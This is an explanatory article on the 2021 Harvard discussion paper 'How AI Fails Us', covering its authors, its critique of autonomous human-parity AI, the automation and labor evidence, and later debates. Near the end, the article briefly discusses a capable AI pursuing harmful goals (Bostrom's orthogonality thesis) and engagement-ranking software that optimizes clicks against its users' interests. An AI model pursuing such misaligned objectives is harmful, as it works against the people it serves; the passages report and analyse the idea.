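# "How AI Fails Us" (2021): the paper, its arguments and its reception

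## What is "How AI Fails Us", and who wrote it?

*How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021), is a discussion paper from Harvard University about the direction of artificial intelligence (AI). Its seven authors argue that the leading AI companies are wrong to pursue autonomous machines that match and then surpass people at more and more tasks. They think this goal wastes talent and money, displaces workers and concentrates power in a small group of engineers. They want funders and researchers to support a wide range of technologies that help people work and make decisions together, an alternative they call "digital plurality".

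"How AI Fails Us" reads more like a manifesto than a research article. Over eighteen pages, it uses economic statistics, the history of computing and theories of intelligence to argue for a change of course. Nearly all of this material had already been published, and the paper contains no new experiment or data set.

### Publication

"How AI Fails Us" is dated 1 December 2021. The Justice, Health, and Democracy Impact Initiative and the Carr Center for Human Rights Policy at the Harvard Kennedy School issued it as a "Technology & Democracy" discussion paper. The Initiative was a joint project of the think tank New America, Brown University's School of Public Health and Harvard's Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics, which hosts the paper online. Joshua Simons edited the discussion paper series as a postdoctoral fellow at the Safra and Carr centers.

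Harvard's catalogues give different dates and classifications for *How AI Fails Us*. The Kennedy School's entry is dated 14 April 2022, so the paper may well be cited as a 2022 work. The school's Ash Center now files it under policy briefs. Both entries are for the same paper, and their abstracts match except for about a sentence.

### The authors

| Author | Field | Affiliation in the paper |
|---|---|---|
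| Divya Siddarth | Political economy and technology | RadicalXChange Foundation and Microsoft |
| Daron Acemoglu | Economics | Massachusetts Institute of Technology |
| Danielle Allen | Political theory | Harvard University |
| Kate Crawford | Social study of technology | University of Southern California and Microsoft Research |
| James Evans | Sociology | University of Chicago |
| Michael Jordan | Computer science and statistics | University of California, Berkeley |
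| E. Glen Weyl | Economics | RadicalXChange Foundation and Microsoft |

Siddarth has said that the paper began as a conversation with Weyl. They knew each other's work, and Allen's, from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. Allen and Weyl had led a Safra Center plan for mass testing, contact tracing and supported isolation, as a co-author of the plan wrote in Marginal Revolution's *The Roadmap to Pandemic Resilience* (2020). The plan itself, *Roadmap to Pandemic Resilience* (Allen, Block and colleagues, 2020), lists both Siddarth and Simons as authors. It called for a federal Pandemic Testing Board with "strong but narrow powers", so these authors did not object to central direction as such, even though they later wrote against centralized technology.

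By June 2021 Siddarth was working in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer and speaking publicly about decentralizing AI, including in an interview on AIhub's *Radical AI podcast* (2021). Weyl had founded RadicalXChange, which promotes new designs for markets and democratic institutions. In 2019 he published an essay, "Why I Am Not a Technocrat", which the paper cites, and in 2020 he and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier wrote another arguing that AI is an ideology, not a technology. The paper draws partly on that idea when it criticizes a vision of AI rather than the technology itself.

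Acemoglu contributed expertise in economics, having spent years with Pascual Restrepo measuring how automation affects wages and employment. In 2021 he led a *Boston Review* forum in *Redesigning AI*, to which Crawford contributed a response. In an extract that MIT Sloan published, he argued that the path of AI is not fixed and that government, changing norms and democratic oversight could change it. Crawford's book *The Atlas of AI*, also published in 2021, traces AI back to the mines, warehouses and data that supply it. A reviewer for boundary 2 online recommended it as a primer for non-specialists.

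Jordan is the only author who made his name developing machine-learning methods, so his doubts carry a different weight from the others'. In a 2018 essay, "Artificial Intelligence – The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", he complained that excitement about a silicon intelligence to rival our own "distracts us". He saw the real task as "bringing together computers and humans in ways that enhance human life", in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2018) quotes. The essay already outlines much of the 2021 paper. Allen, who directed the Safra Center in 2020, brought democratic theory, and Evans brought the sociology of how scientists produce knowledge together.

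Three of the seven authors had ties to Microsoft when it was funding OpenAI, one of the paper's main targets. The title page lists the authors' affiliations, and where they criticize Microsoft's investment they add that the company "employs some of us", but they do not discuss this as a conflict of interest. Their willingness to criticize Microsoft counts in their favor. But they also praise Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, and credit it to OpenAI without mentioning that it belongs to GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary.

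In the acknowledgements, Siddarth and colleagues thank Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, as well as Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, and Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance. Dafoe had co-written a proposal for a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share extreme profits, and the paper criticizes that proposal as inadequate. Being thanked for comments doesn't imply endorsement, but the list suggests that the authors sought comments from people likely to disagree with them.

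### AI in late 2021

The paper appeared about a year before ChatGPT. The best-known language model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. It was trained to predict the next piece of text, and developers mostly used it through a paid programming interface. The general public had hardly used such a system. Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, was a few months old. DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google, had the most celebrated results. Its AlphaGo program had beaten a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and in 2020 its AlphaFold 2 had solved the long-standing problem of predicting a protein's structure.

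According to figures that Siddarth and colleagues take from Stanford's AI Index, AI accounted for more than 14% of venture investment worldwide in 2020, and the computing power used in large training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. Their most striking example is GPT-3, which they say Microsoft spent $1 billion developing in a single year through a company of roughly 150 people. Microsoft announced that investment in 2019 for OpenAI's work in general, not for one model, but the example still gives a reasonably fair picture of how few people directed the money.

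Expectations for AI in 2021 were modest by later standards. The publisher's description of Boston Review's *Redesigning AI* opens with the assurance that AI "will not create superintelligence anytime soon". In February 2022, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* still pointed to driving as something machines could not do as reliably as people. *How AI Fails Us* notes that the phrase "artificial intelligence" was a little rarer in English books in 2019 than at its previous peak in 1988. The paper is about a rich and ambitious industry whose central promise looked distant to most observers, including the paper's own writers.

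### What the authors mean by "actually existing AI"

"How AI Fails Us" calls its target "actually existing AI" (AEAI), meaning AI as the most powerful companies fund it, build it and imagine its future. Its definition starts from three statements of purpose. OpenAI wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", to benefit everyone. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, wants to "solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else". Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook AI Research, aims for "human-level AI". The authors derive three commitments from these statements.

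Human competition is the aim of equalling and then exceeding human ability. OpenAI and LeCun state this aim explicitly. Hassabis does not mention people, so the authors infer it. They argue that if intelligence is a single thing that one can solve, and people are intelligent, then solving it must at least involve outperforming people.

Autonomy means that a machine works independently of human input and oversight, and that its builders count this as success. OpenAI uses the word explicitly. "How AI Fails Us" also finds autonomy in Hassabis's phrase, because there the intelligence goes on to solve everything else on its own. The paper concedes that LeCun's three words show little autonomy and relies on the rest of his work instead.

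The last commitment, centralization, concentrates capital and decisions in the hands of a few engineers. None of the three statements includes it. "How AI Fails Us" presents it as a practical result of the other two commitments, because when people judge a machine by how much it does alone, its makers have reason to put more resources into it and involve fewer people.

The name adapts the Cold War phrase "actually existing socialism", which referred to the Soviet bloc as it was, in contrast to socialism in theory. A footnote in the paper gives this phrase as the model, along with "actually existing capitalism". By adapting it, the authors ask readers to judge AI by what companies do and not by an ideal. They also prepare readers for a long comparison later in the paper between AI laboratories and Soviet planners.

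Siddarth and colleagues give two reasons for not simply opposing AGI. First, AGI names an end state, and they want to criticize what companies are doing now, including the labor and materials they use. Second, many of the seven authors think AGI is too poorly defined to be worth opposing, and fear that attacking it would make it look like a coherent ambition. They also don't want to define AI by its techniques, because neural networks were marginal for much of the field's history and statisticians used similar tools without trying to build a mind. They say that transformers (the type of network behind GPT-3) and reinforcement learning (training by reward) can be useful. Nor do they want to call all digital technology AI, because that would reduce the term to a marketing label.

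### Does the definition fit?

"How AI Fails Us" attributes three commitments to each of three companies. By the authors' own account, the quoted words plainly support only three of these nine attributions: human competition at OpenAI and at Facebook, and autonomy at OpenAI. The others rest on inference or on evidence from elsewhere. The paper's label is meant to describe practice rather than ideals, but its content comes from mission statements, which are ideals. The authors acknowledge this and reply that investment in AI follows visions of the future so closely that the two cannot be separated. That is plausible, but it means the slogans have to be good evidence of what the companies do.

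Both companies' statements were sincere. According to McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled pitching DeepMind to investors in 2010 with that two-step plan and added, "we really meant it". OpenAI's sentence comes from its April 2018 Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) took as a plain declaration that the company meant to make machines smarter than people.

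The Charter as a whole, however, is less one-sided than its most famous sentence. OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. OpenAI also expects to need "substantial resources" and to publish less of its research over time, which is roughly what the authors feared. Because they describe centralization as a consequence and not an aim, only the companies' conduct could refute them, not a promise to avoid it.

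OpenAI's Charter uses the phrase "highly autonomous", which supports the idea of a system that finishes a job without help. People could still supervise such a system and switch it off. The definition in "How AI Fails Us" adds freedom from oversight, but the sentence the paper quotes from the Charter doesn't commit OpenAI to that. The Charter does commit OpenAI to research on making AGI safe.

OpenAI has also changed how it describes its goals. On a later page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, the company defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which keeps the comparison with people but drops autonomy and economic work. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), mentions AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter. He puts "democratization" first and writes that power should be "held in a decentralized way by people". The headline of heise online's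 *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) sums up the shift as less AGI and more about power. Judged by its mission statements alone, OpenAI has moved about halfway towards the view in "How AI Fails Us", but in *Our principles* Altman also defends buying enormous amounts of computing power and bringing more of the supply chain in-house.

LeCun only partly fits the paper's description. The authors were right that autonomy runs through his work. In June 2022 he published a plan for building "autonomous intelligent agents", whose abstract appears in Benzon's post *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. But he rejects the idea of a single general intelligence almost as firmly as they do. "Human intelligence is not generalized at all," he said in a talk covered in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*, and The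 Next Web (2024) quotes him as saying that there is "no such thing as AGI". His laboratory also routinely published its papers, code and data, which doesn't fit well with centralization.

Of the three laboratories, DeepMind fits worst. Siddarth and colleagues admit that it has often avoided a single-minded focus on comparison with people, and they hold up AlphaFold as a model of what AI research should be. Google's James Manyika, introducing an interview in Hassabis and Manyika, describes Hassabis's ultimate goal as using AI to solve problems in science. Even if AlphaFold was a by-product of work toward AGI, which Google DeepMind still names as where AI is ultimately heading, the laboratory with the grandest slogan of the three had produced the authors' favorite example of the alternative, and OpenAI had produced another with Copilot.

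The definition therefore describes an ambition better than it describes any company. The authors come close to accepting this in their conclusion, where they say they do not wish to accuse most AI researchers of violating most of their principles most of the time. If the same laboratories, using the same techniques, produce both the harm and the remedy, the authors need evidence that the ambition to surpass people caused the harm, rather than cheap computing, advertising revenue or an employer's ordinary wish to cut costs. Evidence that AI companies or digital technology did some harm is not enough.

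## Does aiming at human-level AI harm workers and waste effort?

"How AI Fails Us" begins its economic case with the history of automation since the Second World War, mainly in the United States, and uses it to argue that AI companies have chosen the wrong goal.

### Automation and wages since 1947

New technology changes the demand for workers in two opposite ways. Displacement happens when machines take over tasks people used to do, as when robots began to weld car bodies. Reinstatement happens when technology creates new tasks for people, such as programming and repairing those robots. Displacement lowers labor's share, the part of national income that goes to workers, and reinstatement raises it.

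Acemoglu and Restrepo measured displacement and reinstatement in the United States in a 2019 paper, and "How AI Fails Us" reproduces their results. From 1947 to 1987 the two effects roughly cancelled out, and labor's share of income held steady. From 1987 to 2017 displacement sped up, reinstatement slowed and labor's share fell. Productivity growth halved even as displacement sped up. "How AI Fails Us" dates all these changes to the mid-1970s, although the figures it reproduces show the two effects in balance over the whole period to 1987. The productivity slowdown may therefore have begun before the excess automation that the paper blames for it.

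"How AI Fails Us" acknowledges other causes of rising wage inequality, including the growing market power of large firms and weaker regulation, but ranks automation first. Its main evidence is a 2021 estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the rise. The two economists divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and country of birth. They estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over since 1980 by identifying industries where automation had cut labor's share of income and working out which groups had done most of the routine work there. The estimates were high for men without a degree who had worked in factories and low for people with postgraduate degrees. The groups with the highest estimates had the worst wage growth, and differences in the estimates explained 50 to 70% of the differences in wage growth between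 groups.

The estimate covers inequality between groups, so it doesn't explain why pay has diverged among people of the same age and education. Acemoglu and Restrepo also inferred displacement from industry figures, without observing machines replace particular people. They checked whether market power or the decline of unions could explain the pattern instead, and found neither played a major part.

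The estimate has a larger gap as evidence about AI. Siddarth and colleagues concede that the automation of those decades did not use the tools that people now call AI, but say it drew on a robotics tradition that grew out of the AI of the 1980s. But a manufacturer that bought a welding robot wanted cheaper welds, and the welder could lose the job without anyone pursuing general intelligence. The history shows that automation can hurt large groups of workers for decades, but not that the ambition to surpass people was responsible.

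### Human parity as a target

AI researchers usually measure progress by human parity, meaning performance equal to a person's on a given task. "How AI Fails Us" argues that this steers them towards substitutes for workers and away from complements, which make people's work more valuable. A machine built to match a person at an existing job is well suited to replacing that person. Many of the best tools don't imitate any human ability. Video conferencing, for example, helps people talk to each other.

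Researchers who concentrate on existing tasks also neglect new ones, so they add to displacement without adding to reinstatement. "How AI Fails Us" argues that this leads to further waste, because if machines put many people out of work, labor becomes plentiful and there is less to gain from inventing substitutes for it.

"How AI Fails Us" next objects to OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work", which takes today's prices as a guide to what machines should do. Those prices change with technology. Programming is well paid now but would have meant nothing a century ago, and economists long ignored work in the home. Parity with people can also mislead, because a machine can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person, if the machine gets better or if people start to behave more mechanically. Employers had simplified the job of human calculators before any machine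 took it over, and the paper notes that Charles Babbage, who designed calculating machines in the nineteenth century, thought the best human calculators were those who knew the least mathematics.

"How AI Fails Us" does not object to automating work that machines do better. It favors AlphaFold because computers were already better than people at predicting protein structures, and because the results help medical scientists without doing their work for them.

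AlphaFold is a less clear-cut example than they suggest. Laboratories had long worked out protein structures by experiment, often over months, and AlphaFold replaced some of that skilled work. DeepMind also demonstrated its success in a benchmark competition that scored predictions against laboratory results. But AlphaFold was so useful because cheap protein structures made a great deal of further research possible, so it also complemented the work of other scientists.

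### The "uncanny valley" of productivity

In a footnote, Siddarth and colleagues explain why parity with humans might be the worst target. They borrow the "uncanny valley" from robotics and animation, where people like artificial figures more as they become more lifelike, until the figures are almost human and suddenly seem unpleasant. They suspect that productivity has a similar dip near human level, where a machine is good enough to replace a worker but not good enough to bring much benefit.

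The argument depends on people earning more in their jobs than they could produce elsewhere, which is common. For example, some employers pay extra to keep and motivate staff, and many governments tax labor more heavily than machinery.

The footnote gives no figures, so the ones here are made up to illustrate its argument. Suppose a worker earns 20 and would earn and produce 15 in the next best job. If a machine can do the same work for 18, the firm buys it and saves 2, but the worker loses 5. Society is 3 worse off because it has used resources worth 18 to free a worker who produces only 15 elsewhere. If the machine costs 10, the worker still loses 5, but the firm saves 10 and society gains 5.

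| Cost of the machine | Firm's saving | Worker's loss | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 (no purchase) | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | +5 |

The machine harms society only if it costs between 15 and 20. "How AI Fails Us" says that a machine far above human level will not be a significant substitute for labor. That can't be right as it stands, because the firm replaces the worker when the machine costs 10, just as it does when the machine costs 18. The reasoning does hold for improvements to a machine that has already replaced the worker, since making it cheaper displaces nobody else.

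This argument is much weaker if AI moves quickly past parity. The loss of 3 lasts only until the machine's cost falls below 15, so someone who accepted the footnote could conclude that laboratories should hurry. AI has improved fast enough to make a quick move past parity a serious possibility. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites a rise in AI scores on software engineering tests from 4.4% to 71.7% between 2023 and 2024.

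But the figure of 15 holds only if other jobs remain. If AI reaches parity in many occupations at once, displaced workers will compete for the remaining jobs, and their output there may fall. If it falls to 5, even the machine that costs 10 leaves society 5 worse off.

The worker loses whenever the firm buys the machine. The gains go to the firm, to its customers if competition forces prices down, and to the machine's supplier. With software, the supplier's share could be very large. Suppose an AI company charges 18 for a service that uses 3 worth of resources. The supplier makes 15, the firm saves 2 and the worker loses 5, so society gains 12. Automation wastes nothing in this case, and the problem is how the money is distributed.

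### Objections from other economists

ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from a think tank that favors rapid innovation, makes the traditional case for labor-saving machines. If a job needs fewer electricians, those no longer needed can do other work, and total output rises. In the example above, this holds for the machine that costs 10 but not for the one that costs 18. The disagreement is partly about which kind of machine is more common.

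Economists had already debated this in a 2021 Boston Review forum on Acemoglu's essay "Redesigning AI". Aaron Benanav argued there that if firms were replacing people with machines on a large scale, output per hour would be rising quickly. In American manufacturing it grew by only 0.6% a year from 2010 to 2019, compared with 3.1% from 1950 to 1973. Workers were also changing occupations less often than in earlier decades. And South Korea, Germany and Japan used more robots per factory worker than the United States while employing a larger share of their workers in manufacturing. Benanav instead blamed slow economic growth for the lack of good jobs.

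Acemoglu answers the productivity point with "so-so automation", meaning tools that let companies cut jobs without raising productivity much, like the machine that costs 18. Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) gives self-checkout kiosks and automated phone menus as examples. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because heavy automation is now compatible with both fast and slow productivity growth. It also leaves Benanav's other two observations unexplained.

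Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, doubts that so-so automation is common with AI. He argues that companies have to reorganize to use AI, so they adopt it only when the benefit is large. If the firm in the example made changes only when they saved at least 5, the harmful purchases would disappear. Gans also sees no evidence that managers are short-sighted about what workers contribute. The footnote's argument doesn't depend on short-sighted managers, though, because a firm that saves 2 is acting sensibly in its own interest.

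"How AI Fails Us" describes a growing consensus that the direction of technology is the main cause of workers' losses. "Consensus" is too strong a word, since the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies the conditions of American workers, instead blames weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage and changes in economic policy. It argues that with stronger bargaining power, workers would share in the gains from almost any technology. The two explanations are compatible, because workers with little power can't easily stop their employer from automating badly, but they call for different remedies.

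In Boston Review, Daniel Susskind accepted Acemoglu's diagnosis but thought the plan to redirect AI might fail. He compared automation to climate change, where governments have to both cut emissions and prepare for higher temperatures. He asked what would happen if 15 or 20% of people had no work, and suggested a job guarantee or redistribution. Siddarth and colleagues agree that a strong safety net is necessary, but they don't trust companies that promise to share wealth later while doing little about inequality now. Their distrust is reasonable, but a plan is still needed in case redirection fails.

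### "The Turing Trap" and the trouble with choosing in advance

Erik Brynjolfsson, another contributor to the forum, made a similar argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022), published a few months after "How AI Fails Us". He imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated all the work of ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had endless leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

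Brynjolfsson's "trap" is political as well as economic. People whose work is indispensable can demand a share of what they produce, but people who depend on redistribution have little power to stop the machines' owners from ending it. He says researchers, managers and governments all favour automation too much, and points to American tax law, which in 2021 set a top federal rate of 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

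Brynjolfsson is more enthusiastic about human-like AI than the seven authors are, and expects it to bring great wealth. He also admits that officials probably can't define in advance which technologies will help workers and which will replace them, because most do some of each and much depends on how people use them. For example, jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, which could have reduced the number of pilots, but air travel grew so much that airlines hired more. He therefore prefers broad incentives, such as equal taxes on labor and capital, to picking particular technologies. The difficulty affects the seven authors' proposal more than his, because funders who wanted to support only complementary AI would have to make the predictions that he thinks officials probably can't make.

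### Jobs and productivity in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from Brynjolfsson's later work with Chandar and Chen. They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month up to June 2026, and found no widespread loss of jobs to AI. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of jobs.

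Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. This was mostly because employers hired fewer people, and departures did not increase.

The part of the study most relevant to "How AI Fails Us" compares ways of using AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate uses that automate a task from uses that help a person do it. Young people's employment fell in jobs where automation was common. In jobs where people mostly used Claude for help, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This supports the distinction between substitutes and complements. It also counts against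 the idea that a developer's goal determines the outcome, because the same general-purpose model was associated with losses in some jobs and gains in others.

The study does not prove that AI caused the decline. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points. It shrinks to 9 when the economists account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees. It is 8 points, and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, when they also account for remote work and interest rates. Education may be part of how AI has its effect, though, since language models are good at the written knowledge that colleges teach.

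*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not looking. Both findings could be true if graduates are taking jobs in less exposed occupations. That would still harm people who had trained for something else, but less than unemployment would.

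Software development offers a test of whether autonomous AI wastes effort. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Much less of this extra activity reached users. MIT Sloan reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases, and Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps in four marketplaces but no rise in total use.

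They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, the parts of the job that people still have to do and that faster coding doesn't speed up. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that if AI effort becomes 10% cheaper relative to human effort, firms increase their use of AI relative to people by only about 2.5%. This looks like an example of the diminishing returns to pure automation that Siddarth and colleagues predicted. But it also means that tools designed to work alone have so far made human effort more valuable in software, which is what Siddarth and colleagues wanted from AI.

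Acemoglu expects the gains for the whole economy to be small as well. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, by about 0.55% over ten years. He thinks companies will profitably automate about 5% of tasks in the near term, adding 1 to 1.5% to GDP.

Acemoglu's forecast depends heavily on that 5%, which could soon look too low if models keep improving at their recent pace. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, also objects that he leaves out useful new tasks and faster scientific research. The omission is awkward because Acemoglu co-wrote "How AI Fails Us", which treats new tasks as the main benefit of good technology and holds up AlphaFold as a model. Even ten years of small gains would not show that the companies chose the wrong goal, since electricity took decades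 to raise productivity and nobody knows what the same money would have achieved if spent on tools designed to assist people.

### Scoring people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) build on the criticism of human parity by proposing a different kind of test, which would measure how well people perform with AI. Their paper *Position*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning, cites "How AI Fails Us" and points to earlier research in which making an AI system more accurate could make the human-AI team perform worse, because people found the system's mistakes harder to predict.

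Their suggested first experiment would give programmers real problems from open-source software. It would compare people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people who hand work over to AI and check it later. Researchers would record how many problems each group solved, how quickly they solved them, and whether people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test the programmers without AI before and after, to see whether their skills had improved.

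Kulveit and colleagues admit that this would be slow and expensive. Researchers need ethical approval and have to recruit participants. Because participants vary in skill and motivation, results are noisy and hard to reproduce. Simulated users would be cheaper, but they probably show too little of the bias, tiredness and variety of real people. They would therefore use ordinary tests of AI alone for quick screening and save full human trials for systems close to release.

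Even a good team score would not guarantee more work for people. If one programmer with AI can do the work of five, the team scores well, but four programmers may still lose their jobs unless demand for software grows as demand for air travel did. As models improve, comparing the team with AI alone may also show that the person adds nothing in some jobs, which an employer could take as a reason to automate.

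## Is intelligence social, and does the pursuit of autonomous AI concentrate power?

Besides arguing that companies should not aim for human parity, Siddarth and colleagues object to the idea behind that goal, that a single machine could be intelligent on its own. They think this idea misunderstands human intelligence, and they blame it for badly aimed optimization and the concentration of power.

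### Where human ability comes from

Siddarth and colleagues start from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to solve useful problems and make plans that achieve one's ends. They argue that people owe most of this ability to culture. Henrich and McElreath (2003), in *The evolution of cultural evolution*, point out that people with the same basic genes forage in the Arctic, garden in the tropics and herd animals in deserts, a wider range of livelihoods than all other primates have combined. People can do this because they learn from each other and the knowledge builds up. One of the article's examples is the Burke and Wills expedition into inland Australia, whose explorers were tough and well equipped but died where Aboriginal people routinely lived, because they didn't know how to remove the poison from local seeds or catch the fish.

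Reasoning may be social too. The paper cites the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who think reasoning evolved mainly for argument between people with different views. Siddarth and colleagues conclude that a machine with anything like human intelligence will depend on communication and collective memory, not autonomy.

This evidence explains how people acquired their abilities, but it is less informative about what a machine needs once it has them. If Burke and Wills had carried a good manual on local seeds and fish, they might have survived without help from local people, and a language model is a little like an explorer who has read all the manuals.

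### Does "general intelligence" make sense?

According to the Church–Turing thesis, one simple kind of machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation, given unlimited time and memory. People sometimes use this to argue that general intelligence must be possible. Siddarth and colleagues reply that real machines have limited time, and that different designs suit different tasks within that limit.

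"How AI Fails Us" gives an example in a footnote, saying that a flexible description of preferences over one semester's course schedules would need more storage than all the computers on the planet have. This looks exaggerated. A student choosing 5 of 1,000 courses has about 8.25 trillion possible schedules, and a score for each would fit on a few large hard drives. The broader point is still reasonable, because nobody keeps such a list. Students use shortcuts, such as favoring history and avoiding early mornings. But shortcuts also let one machine do well at many tasks without storing an answer for every case.

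A specialized design will usually beat a general one with the same computing power, but that doesn't rule out a system that is good at very many things. OpenAI's definition of AGI only requires machines to outperform people at most valuable work, and people aren't the best possible design for most tasks either. A general system can also write or run a specialized program when it needs one.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, give better reasons for calling the goal ill defined. They list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and its performance on data it has not seen. They also cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to recognize AGI only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, which is very different from the definition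 in OpenAI's Charter.

So people who say they want AGI may want different things. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the problems they describe. If the field must have one aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, though that is at least as hard to define as AGI.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable machine might pursue something worthless or harmful. Siddarth and colleagues also treat this "orthogonality thesis" as a claim that intelligence is one general quality, but it is about goals. Although Bostrom's wording assumes that intelligence comes in levels, the worry does not depend on this, because a machine that is good at 500 tasks and bad at 50 could still use its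 skills for a bad end. Siddarth and colleagues rely on a similar idea themselves when they describe effective ranking software that harms its users.

### Broad models and collective writing

By late 2026, AI models could do far more kinds of work than in 2021. Anthropic reported that Claude had found security flaws in almost every piece of software it examined and could also find mathematical flaws in encryption algorithms. On 2 December, the company published a proof by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades.

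The problem is about linear operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every linear operator maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar always holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. Claude showed that it does not, by constructing an operator that maps no closed subspace into itself except the zero point and the whole space. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal research model found the argument in November, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it and worked with Claude on the presentation.

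Results in such different fields make it hard to argue that broad machine ability is a confused idea. Defenders of the social view can reply that Claude learned from collective human writing. It also drew on other people's work during the proof. On 5 November it read a construction from an OpenAI result on an easier, related problem. That construction built the operator from separate blocks, whereas Claude linked copies of one block through small changes. Anthropic acknowledges that an earlier Claude result, on the Riemann zeta function, combined findings from several human papers.

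The reply is right about where the ability came from, but it weakens the case against autonomy. If a machine can learn from what people have written and then work with little help, it can compete with those same people.

### Debate inside a model

James Evans, one of the paper's seven authors, has since looked for social behavior inside AI models. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), including Evans, gave 8,262 problems to two models trained to write out their reasoning before answering, then used another model to label the text. Self-questioning and changes of perspective were much more common in this text than in text from similar models without that training, even after the researchers controlled for length.

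The group also experimented on a smaller model, in which they found an internal feature that responds to words of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation. They tested the model on Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Strengthening the feature raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

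Kim and colleagues describe this as a "society of thought". The result may only show that the model does better when it stops to check its work, as a person working alone might, and they did find that part of the gain came through more checking and similar habits. Strengthening a random conversational feature helped by about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random feature of another kind, which is some evidence for the social interpretation. But under either interpretation the debate happens inside one model, so it is compatible with autonomy.

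In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) extend the idea to whole societies. They reject the picture of a "single, titanic mind" and expect billions of people to interact with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. This intelligence would be social, but most of the minds would be artificial, and most people would not necessarily have more to do.

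Having many agents also doesn't guarantee a variety of views. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites research in which groups of agents developed shared biases, and other work linking dense communication to premature agreement on scientific ideas.

### Engagement and Goodhart's law

Siddarth and colleagues think autonomous systems are especially prone to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize it hard. Their main example is social media, where companies want satisfied users who keep coming back. Satisfaction is hard to measure, so the companies' software maximizes engagement, such as clicks.

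Suppose 4 of every 100 people who see a useful local news story click on it and are glad they did, while 9 of every 100 who see an angry rumor click on it and regret it. Software that ranks posts by expected clicks will show the rumor first. Writers who notice this will produce more rumors, and clicks will become an even worse guide to satisfaction.

Siddarth and colleagues blame this kind of optimization for much of today's political division, and say that on Facebook it contributed to a genocide in Myanmar. They don't estimate how much of the harm would have happened without ranking.

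Siddarth and colleagues accept that capitalist incentives help explain why companies maximize engagement, but they also blame the habit of turning complicated questions into optimization problems. They point out that clicks are also a poor measure of profit, since a company that cared only about profit would want to know how much each user will bring in over many years, and engagement is a crude guide to that. They add that the profit motive is at least as strong in cryptocurrency, where it has produced different harms, such as hacking and speculative attacks.

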